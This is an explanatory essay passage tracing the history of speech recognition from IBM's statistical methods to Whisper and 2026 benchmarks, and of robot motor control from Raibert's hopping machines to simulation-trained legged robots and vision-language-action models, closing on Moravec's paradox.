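IBM started its speech group in 1972. According to Jelinek, the company was worried that customers would eventually have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Managers lent the group three linguists. Only four of its original members knew anything about speech, and Jelinek himself had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. The group treated a speaker as the sender of a message and the recogniser as a decoder, which has to choose

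Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W)

Here W is a sequence of words and A is the recorded sound. P(A|W), the acoustic model, is the probability of that sound if the speaker said those words. P(W), the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of the words given the sound is P(A|W) × P(W) ÷ P(A). P(A) is the same for every candidate sequence, so the recogniser can ignore it.

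Suppose the recogniser is comparing two candidates that sound almost alike (the numbers are invented).

| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we all want ice cream" | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |
| "we all want I scream" | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.00000003 |

The second fits the sound slightly better, but people say the first a hundred times as often, so the first is about 67 times as likely.

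To calculate the acoustic part, the group used hidden Markov models. A program first cut the recording into slices a hundredth of a second long and labelled each with one of 200 symbols, according to how it sounded. The model of a word is a chain of states, each of which stands for part of a speech sound. It works like this:

1. The model starts in the first state.
2. For each slice, it produces one symbol. Each state has its own probability for every symbol.
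3. It then either stays in the same state or moves to the next, again with fixed probabilities.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it leaves the last state.

The model is "hidden" because the recording shows the symbols but not the states. Suppose a word has two states and a recording has three slices, labelled x, x, y. The first state produces x with probability 0.8, and the second produces x with probability 0.1 and y with probability 0.9. After each slice, the model is equally likely to stay in its state or move on, so each has probability 0.5. If the model spends two slices in the first state and one in the second, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144. If it spends one slice in the first and two in the second, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018. The total, 0.162, measures how well the word fits the recording (ignoring the final step out of the chain).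 Because the model can stay in a state for any number of slices, it can match both fast and slow versions of a word.

A training algorithm calculates values such as the 0.8 and the 0.1 from transcribed recordings, so nobody has to choose them. It starts with rough values and uses them to estimate which state produced each slice of a recording. It then recalculates the values from those estimates and repeats the process. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls the introduction of this algorithm the biggest single advance in the field.

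Estimated probabilities replaced linguistic rules most plainly in the language model. Jelinek recalls that one of the linguists, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" of English, but never did. The group counted word sequences instead. If "want ice" occurs 40 times in a collection of text and "cream" follows it 10 times, the estimated probability of "cream" after "want ice" is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Many good three-word sequences never occur in the collection, and a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognise. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

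Many linguists thought this was misguided. Noam Chomsky judged in 1969 that the "probability of a sentence" was "an entirely useless" notion (quoted in Ney, 2012, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*). The IBM researchers were themselves sure that grammar would improve on counting, and in 1987 they paid for a large collection of sentences with the grammar marked by hand. But when they tried using the parts of speech of earlier words to predict the next word, it did not help.

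By 1984 the group had a system, Tangora, that transcribed sentences from office correspondence almost as fast as people read them out. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, required a pause after each word and had to be trained for each user.

People still designed the structure of the system from what they knew about speech, and the data filled in the numbers. They chose an alphabet of about 50 speech sounds and wrote a pronunciation dictionary that turned "table" into T, EI, B, L. They decided that each sound needed a different model depending on the sounds on either side of it. This gave 50³ = 125,000 models, too many to train, so they had a program group similar ones together. They also designed the processing that reduced the raw sound to a few useful measurements.

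### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to explain the differences. With N words in the correct transcript, the rate is

(S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose the speaker says "please move the meeting to nine on Monday" and the machine writes "please just move a meeting to nine Monday". It has inserted "just", substituted "a" for "the" and deleted "on". That is 3 errors in 8 spoken words, or 37.5 per cent. A machine that inserts many words can score over 100 per cent. The measure also gives every error the same weight, so writing "Sunday" for "Monday" would count the same as writing "a" for "the".

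Conversation was much harder to recognise than dictation, because people hesitate, restart sentences and slur their words. The standard test used Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between American strangers about a set topic. Early statistical systems got more than half the words in conversations wrong, according to *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2021).

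### Deep networks

For about three decades, hidden Markov models used relatively simple statistical formulas to score how well each state matched a slice of sound. Researchers had tried using neural networks for this around 1990, but computers and training methods could not yet handle networks with many layers. By 2012 they could, and Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that a deep network trained on 309 hours of calls cut the error rate on a Switchboard test from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent. The older method still had an error rate of 17.1 per cent when trained on 2,000 hours of data and given several extra stages of processing.

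The change was narrower than in vision, because the network replaced only one component. Engineers kept the hidden Markov model, the dictionary and the language model. They also needed the old system to train the new one, because the old system labelled each slice of the training recordings with its state.

### The human-parity dispute

In October 2016 a team at Microsoft announced that its system transcribed conversations as accurately as people did. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8 per cent on Switchboard, against 5.9 per cent for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives, the system's error rate was 11.0 per cent and the transcribers' was 11.3 per cent.

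Earlier papers had put human error at about 4 per cent, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. So they measured it themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team included the test calls without comment. One person transcribed each short clip and a second corrected it. The result was the error rate of professionals in ordinary work, which is higher than the rate people can reach at their best.

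Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, tried to measure the best that human transcribers could do. IBM's contractor picked experienced transcribers, taught them the conventions of the test and had three of them work independently while a fourth checked the results. The human error rates were lower than those measured before, especially on CallHome.

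| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues also pointed out that the machines had been trained on the voices of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers. Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that their system did worse on the other four speakers, but so did the human transcribers, by about the same proportion. Those four may have been harder to understand, though four people are too few to settle it. Stolcke and Droppo also argued that there is no fixed human error rate, since one could always add more transcribers or let them confer. IBM had used the best of its three transcribers as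 the human figure, and its transcribers apparently heard whole conversations instead of clips.

*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported a word error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard, equal to that of the best human transcriber IBM had tested. A later version of the original paper claiming human parity had a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

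Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the official transcripts used for scoring. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct these transcripts and changed some of the scoring rules. A newer IBM system then had an error rate of 2.3 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the best of four paid human transcription services. The IBM system still had the advantage of familiar speakers, and its developers had tuned some of its settings on the test itself. Even so, the margin is wide enough to conclude that machines had overtaken ordinary professional transcribers on this kind of call.

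In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) found that people transcribing conversations tend to leave words out, particularly "um" and "uh-huh", while machines tend to write the wrong word.

### End-to-end models and Whisper

Meanwhile, researchers were replacing the separate components with a single "end-to-end" network that takes in sound and puts out text. In one method, the network outputs a letter or a blank for every slice of sound. A simple rule then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "nn-ii-n-ee" becomes "nine". In another, a second part of the network produces the text piece by piece, using the sound and the text it has already produced. Neither method needs a pronunciation dictionary or a list of speech sounds.

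OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, applied the second method on a very large scale, training on 680,000 hours of web recordings that already had some kind of transcript, such as subtitles. This is called "weak supervision" because the transcripts are often careless and nobody checks them individually. The developers relied on quantity and automatic filters, including one to remove transcripts produced by other speech recognisers. Whisper could transcribe nearly 100 languages and worked on many kinds of recording without further training. It also sometimes wrote fluent sentences that nobody had spoken, a risk with any system that predicts likely text.

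### Speech systems in 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison of speech recognisers, which covered 86 systems by 27 March 2026. On short English recordings, the best system, from the company Cohere, had an average error rate of 5.4 per cent, and a later version of Whisper had 7.4 per cent. About a third of the open models still reused Whisper's design or its trained parts. Six of the top ten systems combined a general language model with a network that processes sound, so their developers had started from a foundation model. Speech recognisers have also become faster. One small model from Nvidia, with an error rate of 6.1 per cent, transcribes nearly an hour of speech per second on a single processor. Long recordings such as meetings and interviews remain harder, and the best system had an error rate of 7.3 per cent on them.

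Specialising in fewer languages still helps accuracy. When Nvidia extended one of its models from 4 languages to 25, its English error rate rose from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent. Meta's Omnilingual model, which covers 1,676 languages, has an English error rate of 8.1 per cent. It is less clear from the leaderboard how well such systems handle rare languages, because its multilingual test covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

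There is also less evidence on accents and noise. Mansfield and colleagues note that Switchboard's recordings are not noisy and its speakers do not represent the present US population. They cite a 2020 study in which several leading systems had an average error rate more than 80 per cent higher for Black speakers than for white speakers. Companies have since replaced those systems, so the gap may have changed. The leaderboard has no separate ranking for noisy recordings.

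General models are clearly weak at transcribing recordings with several speakers. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 297 recordings in six languages, some with as many as 20 speakers. On the Spanish recordings, Google's general model Gemini 3.8 Flash had an error rate of 23 per cent for words and who said them, compared with 21 per cent for MOSS, a small specialised model. When each word's timing also had to be right within five seconds, MOSS's error rate stayed at 21 per cent, but Gemini's rose to 108 per cent. The best general model with this timing requirement, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, had an error rate of 34 per cent. These results may overstate MOSS's accuracy, because the researchers used it to draft the transcripts that human experts then corrected. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba, which made the Qwen model.

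Speech synthesis, the reverse task, followed a similar course. In 1939 Bell Labs exhibited the Voder, which produced speech while a trained operator worked its keys and a pedal. By the 1980s programs such as DECtalk could read text aloud using rules written by phoneticians, in an intelligible but robotic voice. In the 1990s engineers made synthetic speech sound more natural by joining short pieces of recorded speech. In 2016 DeepMind's WaveNet, a neural network, learned to generate the sound wave directly, at 16,000 values per second. By 2023 Microsoft's VALL-E could imitate a voice from a three-second sample.

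### Timeline

Counting from Audrey, engineers took 23 years to build a system that recognised digits without retraining for each voice, and 32 years to build one that transcribed dictation with pauses. By Microsoft's measure, it took 64 years for a system to match professional transcribers on calls between strangers, compared with 52 years from Roberts's thesis until a system reached the human score on ImageNet.

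| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1952 | Audrey recognises ten digits from one speaker |
| 1971 | ARPA's five-year programme begins |
| 1972 | IBM starts its speech group |
| 1975 | Bell Labs recognises digits without retraining for each speaker |
| 1976 | Harpy meets the ARPA targets with 1,011 words |
| 1984 | IBM's Tangora transcribes a 5,000-word vocabulary, with pauses |
| 1990s | Early statistical systems get over half the words in conversations wrong |
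| 2012 | Deep networks cut Switchboard errors by about a third |
| 2016 | Microsoft reports human parity on Switchboard |
| 2017 | IBM measures a lower human error rate, and Microsoft then equals it |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases Whisper |
| 2026 | The leading system averages 5.4 per cent errors on short English recordings |

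## How did people build robot motor control, and how far has it come?

A walking robot that misplaces a foot starts its next step off balance and falls if the controller doesn't correct for it, whereas a speech recogniser can mishear one word and still get the next one right. Engineers first dealt with this problem by working out the physics of walking and writing rules for it. Since about 2019 they have more often trained neural networks in simulation. Robots can now run and climb trails well, but they still handle unfamiliar objects much worse than people do.

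### Why moving a body is a different problem

Unlike a vision program's labels, a robot's movements change what its sensors measure next, so its controller has to work in a loop of measuring, acting and measuring again. Raibert (1986), in *Legged Robots*, describes an early machine of this kind, a small powered truck that Claude Shannon built from a toy construction set in 1951. It balanced an upright rod, as a person balances a broom on a finger. Driving directly to the right would have dropped the rod, so to travel right the truck first had to drive left, making the rod lean right, and then follow it.

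Sensors, software and motors all add delay, which makes this harder. Suppose a robot balances on a point with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, and starts at rest one centimetre off balance. Without correction, it will be about 1.5 centimetres off after 0.3 seconds, nearly 4 after 0.6 and nearly 10 after 0.9. The same correction therefore helps less the later it comes.

Contact also makes control difficult. A foot moves smoothly and fairly predictably through the air, but when it touches the ground, the forces on the robot change abruptly and depend on whether the foot grips, slips or sinks. A robot climbing out of a car may touch it in many places, and each contact changes which movements are possible.

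Physical trials are also slow, and a robot may break when it falls. A vision program can go through a million stored photographs overnight, but a robot has to take each step in real time. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) estimate that learning a complex skill by trial and error on a real machine takes weeks or months.

### Raibert's hopping machines

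For most of a century, inventors tried to build walking machines out of linkages that moved the feet in a fixed pattern, so the machines could not adjust to uneven ground. In the 1960s Ralph Mosher at General Electric built a 3,000-pound, four-legged truck whose driver moved each leg with a handle or pedal that pushed back when the leg met an obstacle. After about 20 hours of practice, Mosher could make it climb a stack of railway sleepers. In 1977 Robert McGhee's group at Ohio State University used a computer to coordinate the 18 motors of a six-legged walker. The walker stayed upright by always keeping its centre of mass above the area between its feet, and it covered only a few yards a minute.

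Marc Raibert wanted machines that could run, which means leaving the ground and landing without falling over. He started with a single leg, because a one-legged machine has to balance but has no other legs to coordinate. The first version, in 1982, was a body on a springy, telescoping leg. A mechanical restraint confined it to a vertical plane, so it could tip forwards or backwards but not sideways. Raibert's group was surprised to find that three simple controllers, each responsible for one aspect of the motion, were enough to control it.

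**Height.** The machine bounces on its leg spring, and an actuator in the leg adds energy by pushing on every bounce. Higher hops lose more energy, so the height settles where each hop loses as much energy as the push adds. If each push adds 10 joules and each hop loses a fifth of its energy (invented figures), the hop's energy settles at 50 joules, since a fifth of 50 is 10. A stronger push gives a higher hop.

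**Forward speed.** The machine controls its speed by choosing where to put its foot. During a landing, the body passes over the foot. While the foot is in front, the leg pushes the body back, and once the foot is behind, the leg pushes it forward. The two effects cancel if the foot lands halfway along the distance that the body will travel while the foot is down. Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, give the rule as

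foot position = (speed × contact time) ÷ 2 + gain × (speed − desired speed)

where the foot position is the distance ahead of the centre of mass. Suppose the machine is moving at 2 metres per second, each contact lasts 0.2 seconds and the gain is 0.05 seconds (the contact time and gain are assumed values). The first term is 2 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.20 metres. If the desired speed is also 2, the foot lands 20 centimetres ahead and the speed stays the same. If the desired speed is 1.5, the second term adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 metres. The foot then lands 22.5 centimetres ahead, spends more time in front of the body and slows it down. If the desired speed is 2.5, the foot lands at 17.5 centimetres and the body speeds up. The controller predicts the contact time by assuming that it will equal the last one.

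The controller corrects the body's attitude, or tilt, with a motor at the hip that turns the body back towards upright. The turning force is proportional to how far the body has tilted, with a correction for how fast it is tilting. The controller does this only while the foot is on the ground, when the weight on the foot keeps it from slipping.

These three aspects of the motion do affect one another. For instance, swinging the leg forward in the air also tips the body forward. Raibert's controllers ignored these interactions and treated each effect as a small disturbance to correct on the next hop. Raibert considered this division of the problem into three parts more important than any of the formulas.

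The same division of control worked on other machines. Films of a kangaroo on a treadmill suggested that hopping happens almost entirely in one vertical plane, which helped the group build a one-legged machine that hopped freely around the laboratory. A two-legged runner applied the rules to whichever leg was due to land and kept the other leg short and out of the way. For a trotting four-legged machine, the group made each pair of legs act as one. By 1988 the two-legged runner had reached 5.9 metres per second (21 kilometres per hour), though it ran on the end of a boom, with its computer and power supply off board.

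An engineer still had to fit the rules to each body. Raibert and Hodgins later used similar controllers for simulated creatures, and wrote in *Animation of Dynamic Legged Locomotion* (1991) that people "tweaked" the algorithms for each new creature.

### Zero-moment-point walking at Honda

Honda began research in 1986 on a humanoid that could move around indoors and climb stairs. Its engineers started by studying how people and animals walk. Hirai (1999), in *The Honda humanoid robot*, reports that the load on a person's foot is 1.2 to 1.4 times body weight at 2 to 4 kilometres per hour and about 1.8 times at 8 kilometres per hour, and that the engineers used such measurements to set the robot's first specification. Designers of walking machines had a more useful example to copy than designers of vision systems did, because people can watch and measure a moving leg but can't watch their own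 visual system find an edge.

The engineers planned each walk around the *zero moment point*. Gravity pulls a walking robot down, and its own speeding up and slowing down adds an apparent force, like the one that pushes a standing passenger backwards when a train pulls away. The zero moment point is where the line of the combined force meets the ground. If the centre of mass stays at a constant height *h*, then

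p = x − (h ÷ g) × a

where *p* is the zero moment point, *x* is the position of the centre of mass, *a* is its forward acceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The planned motion is possible without tipping only if *p* lies within the area of the supporting foot.

Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.8 metres high and 16 centimetres in front of the ankle, but its toes reach only 14 centimetres in front. If the robot were standing still like this, it would fall. If it is accelerating forward at 1 metre per second squared, *p* is 16 − 8 = 8 centimetres in front of the ankle, which is safely within the foot. The robot can therefore lean past its toes in mid-stride, as people do, as long as the other foot lands in time.

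A computer generates a walking pattern that satisfies this condition, and the joints follow it. Real floors are uneven, so Honda added three corrections, which it compares to what people do when they are about to fall:

1. The robot presses down with part of its foot. If it tilts forward, its toes push down and tip it back.
2. If that is not enough, it accelerates its upper body in the direction of the fall. This creates a backward tipping effect, as on the train passenger.
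3. It then lengthens its next step, because its upper body has moved further forward than planned.

In 1996 Honda unveiled P2, a robot that carried its own computer and power supply and could climb stairs and push a cart. Honda says it was the first autonomous two-legged robot. Its successor, ASIMO, appeared in 2000, and the 2011 version ran at 9 kilometres per hour. Honda has since stopped concentrating on one humanoid with many abilities and now plans a range of robots with separate functions, which it expects to be useful sooner.

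### Model predictive control

Raibert's rules look no further ahead than the next landing. A robot that has to step on particular stones needs to plan further, because its body must start moving towards a foothold before the foot gets there. Model predictive control does this by solving a small planning problem again and again. For walking, a typical version works like this:

1. The program takes the robot's current position and speed, along with the footsteps planned for the next second or two.
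2. It uses a simplified model of the body to predict where the zero moment point would go under different movements.
3. It finds the movement with the lowest total cost over that period.
4. It carries out only the first small part of the plan, measures the result and starts again from step 1.

A simple cost, added up over every moment *k* in the plan, is

Σ [(pₖ − rₖ)² + w × jₖ²]

where *p* is the predicted zero moment point, *r* is where the planned footsteps require it to be, and *j* is the jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes. An engineer chooses the weight *w*. A high value gives smooth movement that follows the footsteps loosely, and a low value does the opposite. If someone pushes the robot, the next measurement shows the new position and the program plans again from there.

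Researchers introduced a method of this family in 2003, and *Capture Steps* (2020) calls it the most popular approach to two-legged walking. Boston Dynamics later made its humanoid Atlas run over obstacle courses by preparing reference motions in advance and using optimisation to adjust them during the run.

The method's results depend on how accurate its model is, and an accurate model takes too long to compute. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that the optimisation methods of the time could not find the best movement for a complicated body with many possible contacts. Engineers therefore simplified the body in the model, smoothed out the contacts or fixed their timing beforehand, and then had to tune the results by hand. Highly trained engineers could spend months on a controller for one robot, or even for one new manoeuvre.

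### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015 DARPA, which had paid for Harpy, tested such engineering in a public competition prompted by the Fukushima nuclear accident. Robots had one hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. DARPA degraded the communications between the robots and their human operators so that the operators could not control every movement.

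Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report, and Robohub counted ten that scored more than half the available points. A South Korean team won the $2 million prize with DRC-Hubo, a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels fitted to its knees. The team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, told IEEE Spectrum that two-legged walking was "not very stable yet" and that wheels were the simplest way to avoid falls. The robot finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. It took about three minutes to turn a valve and 13 and a half to do the surprise task, moving a plug from one socket to another. Oh had planned how the robot would get out of the car by climbing in and out several times himself and noting which parts of his body he used.

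In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Small differences from practice caused failures. One team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had rehearsed with, and another team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground level was four centimetres out. Several teams had software bugs that extensive testing had missed. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. No team used the stair rail, although a person would have reached for it without thinking. Avoiding extra contacts such as this simplified the calculations, but it also made the climb riskier.

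Each of the top six teams also had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the operators caused many of the failures and deserved the credit for the good performances, although they had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem. People still did much of the perception and planning while the robots worked, so the competition tested human-robot teams more than motor controllers.

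### Learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward and adjusts itself to score higher. Nobody has to work out the movements, but the program needs a huge number of attempts. A simulator can provide these easily, but the controller may come to depend on details of the simulator that don't match the real robot, a problem researchers call the reality gap.

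Hwangbo and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Intel, found a practical way across it using ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Each step of the training worked as follows:

1. A neural network received the position and speed of the simulated body and its joints, and a command such as "forward at 0.5 metres per second".
2. The network produced a target position for each of the 12 joints.
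3. The simulator calculated how the body would move.
4. A reward function scored the result, and the learning algorithm made well-scoring actions more likely.

The researchers simulated the rigid parts of the body with ordinary physics. The motors were too complicated for that, so they recorded the real ones for less than four minutes and trained a second network to predict the force each command would produce. They also trained the controller on 30 versions of the robot, with masses randomly varied by up to 15 per cent and centres of mass shifted by up to two centimetres. A controller that worked on all 30 was likely to work on the real robot too. The simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and each training session took at most eleven hours on one desktop computer.

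The real ANYmal then ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating the previous record of 1.2. In a test with changing commands, its average speed error was 0.14 metres per second, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-designed controller. It also learned to get up after a fall, and did so from all nine positions the team tried, including one almost upside down. The model of the motors was essential. Controllers trained with either of two simpler motor models fell before completing one step, even though the team had spent more than a week tuning one of those models by hand.

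That robot walked on flat ground. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, extended the method to rough ground, using only the robot's sense of its own joints and balance. Direct training failed because the network made too little progress to learn from. They instead trained a "teacher" network that received the exact shape of the simulated ground and the forces on the feet, then trained a "student" network to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real sensors could measure. A program adjusted the terrain during training to keep it hard but passable. For example, a robot that cleared every 5-centimetre step but no 20-centimetre one would get steps in between.

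The simulator contained only hard surfaces such as hills and steps, but the real robot also walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. It also learned to lift a trapped foot higher, a reflex that nobody had specified. Two robots used the controller in four one-hour missions of a later underground DARPA contest, and the controller never failed.

A robot that can't see a step only detects it by walking into it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a map of the ground's height, built from cameras or laser scans. Such maps are often wrong, because tall grass looks solid and depth sensors can fail on snow, which is highly reflective. The researchers therefore put errors and gaps into the simulated maps, and the network learned to use the map when it was reliable and otherwise go by feel. The robot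 walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the earlier version, and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, whereas the earlier version began to fail at 20 centimetres.

The robot ANYmal hiked a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in Switzerland in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner estimated for people. It did not fall, and it stopped only to have its batteries changed and a detached shoe fixed. Its controller received speed and direction as commands and decided how to move the legs.

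People still specified a great deal. They built the simulator, chose what to randomise and by how much, designed the range of terrains and chose the networks' inputs. They also wrote the reward function, which language models can now do too. Rewarding speed alone can produce violent, jerky movement, so designers add penalties for things like abrupt commands and heavy impacts. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days to tune the reward for walking. The reward for getting up took about a week, mainly because the first versions swung their legs too fast or hit fragile parts. The person who did that work had never used a real robot before. Tuning a reward for days had replaced months of work on a controller, but only after the researchers had built a fast simulator and a good model of the motors.

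Hands are harder to simulate than feet, since fingers make many small contacts with objects that bend and slip. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in randomised simulations to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary program worked out which turns to make. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent on the hardest ones.

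### Vision-language-action models

ANYmal's controller can make the robot walk, but it could not respond to "put the cup in the sink" because its training never connected words or pictures of cups with movement. A vision-language-action model starts from a foundation model that already handles pictures and text. Developers train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, usually controlled by a person, so that it outputs movements.

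Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, treats movements as another kind of text. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps. If, for example, a hand could move up to 5 centimetres left or right at a time, 2 centimetres to the right would be 70 per cent of the way along the range, or about step 179. Eight numbers describe one action: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one for whether to stop. The model receives a camera picture and an instruction, then predicts the eight numbers the way a language model predicts words.

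This let the robot use some knowledge from the web. RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were not in the robot recordings, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model that lacked this knowledge. But it did not learn new kinds of movement. It could use a practised grasp on an unfamiliar object, but it could not fold a towel if no recording showed something similar.

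RT-2's largest version also produced only one to three actions a second, far too slow for balancing, whereas Raibert's computer had updated its commands 125 times a second. Later designs address this limit in different ways. In 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which produces up to 50 movements at once by starting from random numbers and refining them into a smooth sequence. Helix, which the robot maker Figure announced in 2025, combines a large model that interprets the scene several times a second with a small one that controls the upper body 200 times a second. Such systems reuse a general model's knowledge of objects and language, but they still include a part specialised for movement.

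### Robot skill in 2025 and 2026

Robots have improved fastest at running on prepared roads. At a humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and only six of 21 robots finished. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. Drones have also beaten expert human pilots. In 2023, a University of Zurich drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, and in April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat leading pilots at a competition in Abu Dhabi. In each case, the course was known in advance and success was easy to measure.

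Machines have also become reliable at handling familiar objects in a fixed place. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that one of its models had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The model had practised on real robots while people corrected its mistakes, which roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. In April 2026 Generalist reported an average success rate of 99 per cent on a set of repetitive jobs such as folding boxes, up from 64 per cent for its previous model, after about an hour of robot data for each job. Both companies tested their own products on tasks they chose themselves, so the figures show what is possible after practice on a job but are little guide to performance on an unfamiliar one.

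The evidence from unfamiliar homes is weaker. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms. The developers had recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots working in around 100 homes, but over 97 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other robots and web pictures. The model did better in new homes when its training data covered more homes, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test home. But the tasks were simple, and it still made mistakes that a person would not.

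An independent contest gave a lower estimate. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set teams 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, with 200 human demonstrations of each. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Simulation can make some kinds of handling harder than in reality, but most people could do nearly all of these chores in a house they had never visited.

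Robots are limited by their hardware as well as their controllers. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried one, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even though a company employee was controlling it remotely. A person was supplying the intelligence, so much of the delay must have come from the robot's hands, its sensors and the remote connection. People have thousands of touch sensors in each hand, while many robots have a two-fingered gripper and a camera.

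Robots match or beat people at running on roads, racing drones and repeating a practised handling job. A four-legged robot has also matched the recommended pace on a mountain trail. Robots do not match people at handling unfamiliar or soft objects, working by touch, or doing a range of chores in a house they haven't seen before. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people use without effort are often the hardest to build into machines.

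### Timeline

ANYmal's hike came 45 years after McGhee's computer-controlled walker, and a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record 30 years after P2's first public steps. Robots have not yet reached a comparable milestone in general skill with their hands.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Shannon's truck balances an upright rod |
| 1977 | McGhee's six-legged robot walks under computer control |
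| 1982 | Raibert's one-legged machine hops and balances |
| 1986 | Honda begins its humanoid research |
| 1996 | Honda unveils P2 |
| 2003 | Researchers introduce look-ahead planning of the zero moment point |
| 2015 | Three of 23 teams complete the DARPA Robotics Challenge |
| 2019 | ANYmal runs and gets up after falls, using controllers trained in simulation |
| 2020 | ANYmal crosses mud, snow and rubble without using cameras |
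| 2022 | ANYmal completes a mountain hike at about the recommended human pace |
| 2023 | RT-2 outputs robot movements as text |
| 2025 | π0.5 does simple chores in homes outside its training data |
| 2026 | A humanoid runs a half-marathon faster than the human record |

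## What took the time: ideas, computing power or data?

The people who built these systems had general intelligence, yet they took about half a century to build ones that matched humans at naming objects in photographs, and longer for transcribing telephone calls. In that time they found better methods, got faster computers and collected far more examples, often at the same time. Designing a module takes a great deal of thought if they spent most of those years looking for methods, but it may take much less if they were mostly waiting for computers or data.

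### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how difficult these skills are.

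The three histories give this explanation mixed support. A machine beat the world chess champion 18 years before one passed the human score on ImageNet, as Moravec would expect. But machines took longer to match people at transcribing conversation than at labelling photographs, even though language is much younger than sight. Robots also run well but handle unfamiliar objects badly, although legs are older than hands. Three skills are a small sample, the dates depend on the chosen milestones, and recognising speech also uses the old sense of hearing. Still, ranking the skills by age alone gives the wrong order of progress.

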